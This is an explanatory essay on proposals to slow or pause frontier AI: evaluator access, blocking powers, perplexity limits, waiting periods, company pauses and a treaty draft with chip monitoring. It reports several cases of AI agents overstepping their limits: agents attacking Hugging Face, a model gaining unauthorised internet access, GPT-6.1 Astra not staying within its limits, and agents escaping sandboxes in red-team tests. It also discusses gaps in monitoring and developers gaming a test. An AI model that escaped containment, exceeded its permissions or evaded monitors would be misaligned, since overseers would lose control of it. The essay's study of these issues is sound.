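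Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators employee-like access in September. Both have let evaluators in, but have not given them everything that Amodei described. In METR's study, for instance, Anthropic withdrew one of the planned checks. thezvi writes that access has fallen short because the companies have valuable secrets to protect and find full access expensive and annoying to provide.

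The companies' concern is reasonable, since an evaluator who learned a new training method could take it to a competitor. But bank supervisors regularly see confidential information, under laws that punish them for revealing it. Similar laws could let AI evaluators see more without letting them publish what they see.

Inspectors also need enough staff to keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, would have to examine each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government might do better to run the assessments itself than to build a new industry of private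 assessors.

### The power to block a model

Amodei's fifth principle goes beyond inspection: authorities could block the training or deployment of a model whose abilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Suppose testers found that a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Before training anything stronger, the developer might have to show that the model reliably refused such requests and that thieves could not steal its weights. Amodei's fourth principle, a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successors, is a form of slowdown.

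This differs considerably from what Amodei wanted in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that the American government be able to block the deployment of models that failed tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can keep an unsafe aircraft from carrying passengers but does not stop the manufacturer from designing the next one. Similarly, the June proposal dealt mainly with the use of models, whereas the November one could apply to their improvement.

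In mid-June the American government imposed export controls on Fable, a version of Anthropic's Mythos model with extra safeguards. The controls applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic decided it could comply only by withdrawing Fable from everyone. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June, after the company changed its protections, as Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* recounts. Officials can therefore block a model without a new law. But they improvised with a power meant for something else, and Anthropic remained free to train other models.

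The Mint article raises another drawback of blocking release without limiting training. If companies kept improving models that the public could not use, a few insiders would gain a great deal of power, and eventually releasing several generations of progress at once could cause chaos. Limiting training as well would keep the gap between internal and public models smaller.

Legislators disagree about how severe a danger must be before anyone can intervene. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power would cover work to improve AI. But a laboratory starting a training run might be months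 away from a dangerous model, so its lawyers could argue that the risk was not imminent.

Anthropic's October draft also set a high threshold, letting the government block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide, and no other federal body could order a company to stop releasing a model. The draft would also have overridden parts of state law, although in his November essay Amodei asks Congress to leave states free to adopt stricter rules.

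Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation. He liked much of the November essay but said that "Anthropic has to be judged on the basis of its actions", and pointed out that the October draft was the only federal bill the company had supported. Anthropic could easily answer him by backing a bill that contained all five of Amodei's principles.

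Other critics doubt that thresholds can work at all. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably judge how dangerous a model could become. They fear that companies would continue to act dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, said that nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

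Both objections depend on what happens when a test is inconclusive. A drug company can't sell a new medicine unless trials show that it works and is reasonably safe. If AI developers had to prove safety in the same way and nobody knew how, development would halt at the threshold. But in the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised, an unfinished test counts in the developer's favour. So two laws with identical thresholds could have almost opposite effects on AI improvement.

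Voluntary thresholds are weaker still. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous abilities, once committed the company to stop if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. The third version, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment, as Calvin notes in a list of complaints.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

A threshold also needs a measurement. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until people were better able to understand and monitor AI. He gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of a suitable milestone, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and look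 for signs of misbehaviour. They are of little use if the written reasoning leaves out what led to the answer.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out the broader idea in an OpenAI statement calling for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before they passed each threshold. For the first threshold, the test would be whether people could still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly obedient AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

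Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might agree to a different limit, a cap on how much AI's abilities grew each year. Abilities would keep rising under that cap even if safety research made no progress, whereas the new proposal could hold them at the first threshold for as long as monitoring failed to improve.

**Perplexity** measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that it gave to the correct ones:

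**perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)**

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 0.69, and their average is 1.21. The perplexity is exp(1.21), or about 3.36. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 3.36 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

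OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which would be 1.21 in this example. Free Press Journal gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. So the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, then 40%, then 47%.

Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability would be about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. That uncertainty is a good reason to set a limit above that range, since lower scores mean better models. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he proposed no first limit and no date.

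Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. Suppose two models both give the word "unhappy" a probability of 0.25. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 4. The other splits it into "un" and "happy" and gives each part a probability of 0.5, so its perplexity is 2, even though both models predict the word equally well.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring the error per byte of text instead, which would remove this difference. Microsoft has also reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The two scores are comparable only because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and OpenAI let it use the same test text.

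More seriously, perplexity measures only pretraining. Longer reasoning makes a model much more capable but does not lower its perplexity. Pachocki himself concedes this, according to Mint's *Explained*. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, even though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is much more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed all of that progress. It might also shift research from pretraining to reasoning.

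A limit would also give developers, who normally want to look as capable as possible, a reason to score badly on the test. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. A developer could train on less code, score worse on this sample and still build a model that was better at designing viruses. Any agreed test would need many kinds of text, chosen by someone other than the developer.

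Perplexity is also a poor way to compare AI with people, a comparison that Altman and Brockman's first principle requires. In a 2022 experiment by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, people were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models. By that measure, AI passed people years ago, when it could barely do arithmetic. OpenAI's scores are still useful for tracking one company's pretraining over time, but a limit set relative to people would need tests of what people and AI can each do.

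### The rules that exist now

The European Union has the strongest binding rules. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, and the strictest duties apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

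Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a company, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Companies that disobey can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

This power to refuse is real, but it applies mostly to sales in Europe. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A company could withdraw a model from Europe, keep selling it elsewhere and use it to develop the next one. Losing European customers would reduce the company's revenue, so the Commission can make improving AI less profitable but cannot forbid it.

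American states have focused on disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Amodei considers the Illinois law, SB 315, to be similar transparency legislation.

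California requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, but the company writes that framework itself. New York's legislature went further and passed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that removed the ban before the law took effect.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has even less force, because no court can enforce it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company to oversee safety. Amodei welcomed the Accord but, according to InfoCom, warned that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments may be enough to endanger the public.

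| Rule or proposal | Status | Who can say no | What they can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | European Commission | A model's availability in the EU |
| California and New York laws | Binding, New York's from 2027 | No official | Nothing, but states can fine companies that fail to report |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Each company | Whatever it chooses |
| Frontier Act | Bill | Secretary of commerce | Development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
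| Amodei's fifth principle | Proposal | Authorities that Congress would have to name | Training and deployment beyond set thresholds |

The rules in force are therefore much better at revealing what developers do than at stopping them. One practical advantage of the Accord is that six companies accepted it within weeks of Amodei's first essay. It could also prepare the way for law. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks and that legislation made it binding only later.

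### Tools instead of autonomous general systems

Some people would rather limit the kinds of AI developers build than inspect every system. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes such limits in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger comes mainly from systems that combine high intelligence, generality (the ability to do many kinds of task) and autonomy (the ability to pursue goals without supervision). He would ban the most powerful of these systems and let developers keep building AI that lacks at least one of the three properties.

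AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly capable but does only one kind of task and pursues no goals in the world. A self-driving car is autonomous, but it can't write software. Aguirre calls the systems he favours "Tool AI", and he expects them to provide most of the benefits people want from AI, including new medicines.

His plan has four main parts. Governments would first track large quantities of computing power. They would then cap the computation used to train a model, at a suggested 10²⁷ operations, and the rate at which anyone could run one, at 10²⁰ operations a second. Developers of systems that were intelligent, general and autonomous would face strict liability and pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. Finally, safety rules would become stricter as a system came closer to combining all three properties, so companies would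 have a financial reason to leave one out.

This would redirect AI's improvement, and the caps would also slow it. But a fixed cap on computation weakens as algorithms improve, so governments would have to keep lowering it to hold capability steady.

Autonomy is also easy to add. A person can ask a general model what to do next, carry out its advice, report the result and ask again. A short program can do the same without the person. In March 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a programmer published AutoGPT, which did this with existing models. It worked badly, but a stronger model in the same program would work better. A rule that banned only autonomy would therefore be hard to enforce, and Aguirre's plan depends heavily on limiting how intelligent general models become.

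The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools would lose to agents because an agent can act faster than a person using a tool and can gather the information it needs to learn. Competition can therefore discourage human approval across a whole industry. If one company sells a tool that waits for its user and another sells an agent that finishes the job overnight, many customers will choose the agent. A law could prevent this within one country by binding all sellers, but companies in countries without the law would still have the advantage. For this reason, Aguirre wants an international agreement to support his plan.

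Narrow tools can also be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had a program that they used to find medicines look for poisons instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted to be more toxic. The program could not have escaped anyone's control or made the molecules itself. Aguirre's plan would reduce the danger from systems that act on their own far more than the danger from people who misuse a tool, so governments would still need to test powerful tools and control who could use them.

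## Pauses by single companies

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the main developers. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

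No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have done part of what the letter asked without agreeing to it. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and later claimed that Gemini beat GPT-4 on most tests. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

The letter asked everyone to stop together. Companies began to pause three years later, but each acted alone, usually for a few weeks.

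### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In September 2023, as the letter's six months were running out, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and to pause if its safeguards were not strong enough. Other leading companies then published similar policies, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

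A company has the strongest reason to change a promise to stop when stopping is expensive, which is also when the promise matters most. Anthropic originally said it would define its fourth level of safety measures before it released a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. By then, its policy gave general thresholds for the fourth level, but not the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

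In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge itself. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, Anthropic would rarely have such a lead.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because if Anthropic paused regardless of what its rivals did, a less careful company might take its place at the frontier. But companies have the most reason to cut corners when the race is close, so the new policy releases Anthropic from its pledge when a pause might be most useful.

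### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic nevertheless delayed a major training run later that year. OpenAI paused some of its work twice and also shelved a model.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind | Work on GPT-6 Astra that met stricter controls | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Dates came from OpenAI |
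| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Security tests, including attempted break-outs by AI agents | 11 days | Dates came from OpenAI; METR and Redwood Research had not verified its repairs |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | Public release planned for October | OpenAI did not promise to stop internal work on it | No end date announced | Anyone could see that it was not on sale, but not how OpenAI used it |
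| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | Other research, and sales of existing models | At least six weeks, to January | Dates came from Anthropic |

OpenAI described the August pause in its September document *Path to Astra*. The Wall Street Journal first reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September.

OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company disclosed this about three weeks later, on 23 October.

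The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's security during a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked this.

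Anthropic's delay is unusual because the company says it was not responding to an incident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

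### What a six-week delay costs

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, a company at the frontier that made no progress for six weeks would end up about 1.7 points below where it would otherwise have been. A three-month lead equals about 3.6 points, so the six-week stop would use up nearly half of it. OpenAI's 11-day pause would amount to less than half a point.

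WPXI reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. He is right about a complete pause by a company in a close race.

But Anthropic has not stopped all its research. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the pause in pretraining delays dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Three days of progress adds about 0.1 points on Epoch's index. An effect this small is plausible because researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models while they wait. When pretraining begins, they can also use a better recipe than they had in November.

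The delay may affect the world's best AI even less than it affects Anthropic, since other companies can advance the frontier in the meantime. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of programming agents compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Customers who wanted a newer model therefore didn't have to wait for Anthropic. The releases aren't evidence that Google sped up in response to the delay, because it must have started training these models well before Amodei announced it.

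### Waiting periods

Anthropic's other voluntary measure may slow the company more. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. It can use the model for safety, security and alignment work straight away. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps, including this one, as experiments, which the company could later abandon.

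Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on all frontier companies. It would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified government agency could extend it. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He thinks AI may soon be able to improve itself recursively without any human involvement, and he wants to prevent this. During the wait, only older models, which people had had more time to study, could help build new AI.

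Suppose a company produces a new model every 120 days and can't start on the next one without the latest. A 60-day wait would stretch each cycle to 180 days and cut the pace by 33%. A 90-day wait would stretch it to 210 days and cut the pace by 43%. Anthropic's 14-day wait would cut the pace by about 10%.

In practice, researchers can work with the previous model during the wait. If they work at a fraction *s* of the speed they would reach with the new one, each cycle takes

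**120 + wait × (1 − s)** days.

For example, if they work at 80% of full speed during a 60-day wait, they do 48 days of work and lose only 12. The table shows how much the pace would fall.

| Speed with the previous model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 33% | 43% |
| 50% | 6% | 20% | 27% |
| 80% | 2% | 9% | 13% |

The wait therefore has little effect when each model is only slightly better at research than the last, and more when a new model would greatly speed up the work, which is the situation Amodei is worried about. This is an advantage over a fixed delay to pretraining, which does not become stricter as AI gets better at research.

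Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the longer-term effect with the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are longer than the waits because each new AI system has to wait. They are still modest because research continues with the best system already in use, which is only slightly behind.

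Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. They also come from the same model of AI progress that Gould and Bostock used, so the two sets of results do not independently confirm each other.

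All these delays fall well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days. At that ratio, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The ratio was higher for the 14-day wait, which suggests it falls as waits get longer, so a one-year delay might require a wait of more than 174 days.

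The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter version, in which companies could not use an AI for AI research until at least nine months after it was trained. It also favours limits on the computing power companies use for AI research. Unlike the waiting period, these limits would also slow research done with older models.

### Could anyone check the dates?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The company also decides when its safety work is good enough to go ahead. Outsiders have no direct way to tell a delay for safety from one Anthropic would have needed anyway, for instance because a data centre was late.

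Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. Anthropic had already said in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Companies can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus, and even Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably moved. The prospectus is much weaker evidence of how long the delay lasted or how much it slowed the company's research.

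The 14-day rule is also hard to check. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Even an honest company can find it difficult to separate safety work from other research. If researchers use a new model to find out why an older one ignores instructions, their findings may make the next model both safer and more useful.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to make the start of a waiting period verifiable. During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints. For each checkpoint it wanted to use, a company would send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the exact weights. Changing the weights would change the hash, so the auditor could later confirm which version the company had filed without ever seeing the weights. The company could then use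 that checkpoint only for safety testing until the required number of days had passed.

Under this plan, the wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The auditor could let a company use one named checkpoint early in an emergency, for example to counter a model already causing damage. The company could also keep training during the wait. annawang decided against banning this because companies might respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing, and because unused research ideas would pile up.

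A hash proves that a company had a certain model by a certain date, but it doesn't prove that the model went unused during the wait. An auditor would need records of which programs ran on the company's chips and which models they called to check that. Evaluators who work inside the companies could inspect such records if they had the access that Amodei says they should have. Anthropic could therefore make its 14-day rule much more credible before any law required it.

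### Does Anthropic gain from its own delay?

Amodei published his essay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Tech Trenches, the company's warnings about danger tend to come close to product launches or fundraising. For instance, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. It released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading. The company delayed a training run that customers couldn't see, but released its products for that season.

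Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out. Investors evidently did not panic about the delay, but the rise is poor evidence that they liked it. MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The delay had also been public for a month, so investors could already have taken it into account.

The timing does not show that the delay is insincere. Anthropic released several models and sold shares in the autumn of 2026, so almost any announcement would have fallen near a release or a share sale. A better test is whether the company accepts losses that bring it little publicity. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, it gave up more for a decision that attracted much less attention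 at the time. But a company can keep using a model that it holds back from release.

Critics also suspect that Anthropic wants rules its smaller competitors could not afford. Freedom Bunker paraphrases Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, as telling his followers that such rules would let the leading laboratories "close the club behind them". But the law Amodei proposes would apply only to frontier companies, and a company near the frontier already has to spend billions on chips, so inspections would add relatively little to its costs.

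A waiting period might even help smaller competitors. If the law used the wording of Anthropic's own rule, only a company that advanced the frontier would have to wait, so a company still catching up could use each new model immediately.

### Losing ground to less careful rivals

The same feature is a problem if the companies catching up are less careful. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait eventually sets a company back about four months. If only American companies waited and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the American companies would lose between a third and two-thirds of a lead of six to 12 months. Amodei would combine the waiting period with stricter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of foreign data centres to try to preserve the lead. thezvi thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

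Inside the United States, the companies can't easily tell how careful their rivals are. OpenAI wrote on 30 November that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It didn't say how much the pause had hurt its competitive position. The estimate above implies that an 11-day pause can't have set back technical progress much, though it may have delayed a product or disrupted a large team's work.

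Amodei replies that a careful company can change what its rivals do, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the press.

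Some independent evidence supports this. Other companies published scaling policies after Anthropic did, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators. But a company gives up much less by adopting these practices than by pausing. Anthropic also later dropped the part of its scaling policy that would have made it stop, which suggests that a company can weaken a norm it created.

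Amodei admits a tension in his strategy, because a company has more influence on its rivals when it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks the added influence isn't worth the speedup, since rivals copy Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence as well as its safety practices. He also notes that a company in second place can still set an example, which Amodei accepts. If they are right, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing all of its influence.

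The pauses have at least weakened the claim that any interruption would ruin a company. Anthropic disclosed its delay in October and still raised $81 billion the following month, in the largest initial public offering on record. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed within two weeks. These cases provide little evidence about a year-long pause, during which a company might lose most of its customers if competitors kept releasing better models.

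### What the companies did with the time

Even a short pause can be useful if people can fix problems quickly. During OpenAI's 11-day pause, the company had AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it repaired the flaws before it resumed training, and that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

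Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Many of the first group came from the teams that train and run its models, so the transfers may by themselves slow improvement. The company has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, or how many Anthropic would have fixed without the delay.

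Security work suits short pauses because a team can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix within days. Nobody knows how long it would take to ensure that a superintelligent system will act as people intend. If it takes many years, as Lifland expects, a six-week pause could make Anthropic's weights harder to steal but would hardly change the chance of losing control of a much more capable model.

No company could pause long enough for that work unless its rivals also paused. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states building AI first would not apply to such a pause. thezvi suspects Amodei would still oppose it, because he expects great benefits from AI and believes people can build it safely.

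## Pauses agreed between states

A government can order every AI company on its territory to pause at the same time, so that none of them loses customers to the others. But a country that pauses alone risks losing ground to other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China paused, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. A pause of many years therefore needs an agreement that covers nearly every country and lets each one check that the others are complying.

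### Two proposals

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published a draft agreement that would halt the improvement of general AI until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but think people can delay it long enough to prepare.

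In the timetable that Gan (2026) summarises in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI keeps improving until it matches the best human experts in 2035, and development then pauses until 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities.

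MIRI's researchers want to stop before AI can automate AI research, whereas Plan A pauses well after that point. Plan A would therefore give people more of AI's benefits, but its inspectors would have a harder job, because once AI systems can do expert research, a country might secretly improve its AI just by running the models it already has.

### Who signs, and what they limit

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that set detailed rules and coordinated inspections. Other countries would have a strong reason to sign, because only signatories could buy AI chips or own large numbers of them.

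Taiwan, the home of TSMC, can't easily join a treaty with China. Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement, like Taiwan's existing agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on nuclear inspections.

The draft limits the computation used for training, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Computation used | Rule |
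|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

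The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and a thousandth of the cap that Anthony Aguirre suggests. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the agreement would have banned it. People could keep using the models they already had.

Since more efficient methods would soon undermine these limits, the draft also bans research into better ways to train general AI, into training across scattered sites, and into better AI chips. Scientists could still develop AI for specific purposes, such as diagnosing diseases or finding new drugs.

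### Counting chips and watching data centres

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few people own that many. Each country would also give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days.

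Anyone who wanted to move these chips would have to give two weeks' notice and get approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

The 16-chip limit fits the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore train a small model, but training a banned one would take years.

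Inspectors would then have to find out whether the registered chips were training models or serving customers. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so the technical body could require slow connections between them. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure the chips' power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. If they still couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

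Inspectors would probably need to be on site at first. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop monitoring devices inside chips that could resist tampering by a capable state. They knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate.

### Finding a breach

A country that wanted to cheat on a pause could hide a small data centre more easily than a large one. Scher and colleagues think a site with more than 100,000 H100 chips would be hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

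For smaller sites, investigators would depend more on sales records, whistleblowers and interviews. The agreement would cancel any contract that stopped an employee from reporting a breach, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors would interview AI researchers and track where they worked. This seems feasible for the most important researchers, because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred are essential to building frontier models.

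A country could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. Once the Executive Council approved it, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these visits a year.

However, the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues based this procedure, is stricter because its council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of the members vote against it. Barring countries from voting on inspections of themselves could remove the veto, but both powers might refuse to sign such a version. Without that change, each would have to rely on its own spies and satellites to check sites that the other refused to open.

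### What follows a breach

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a breach, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

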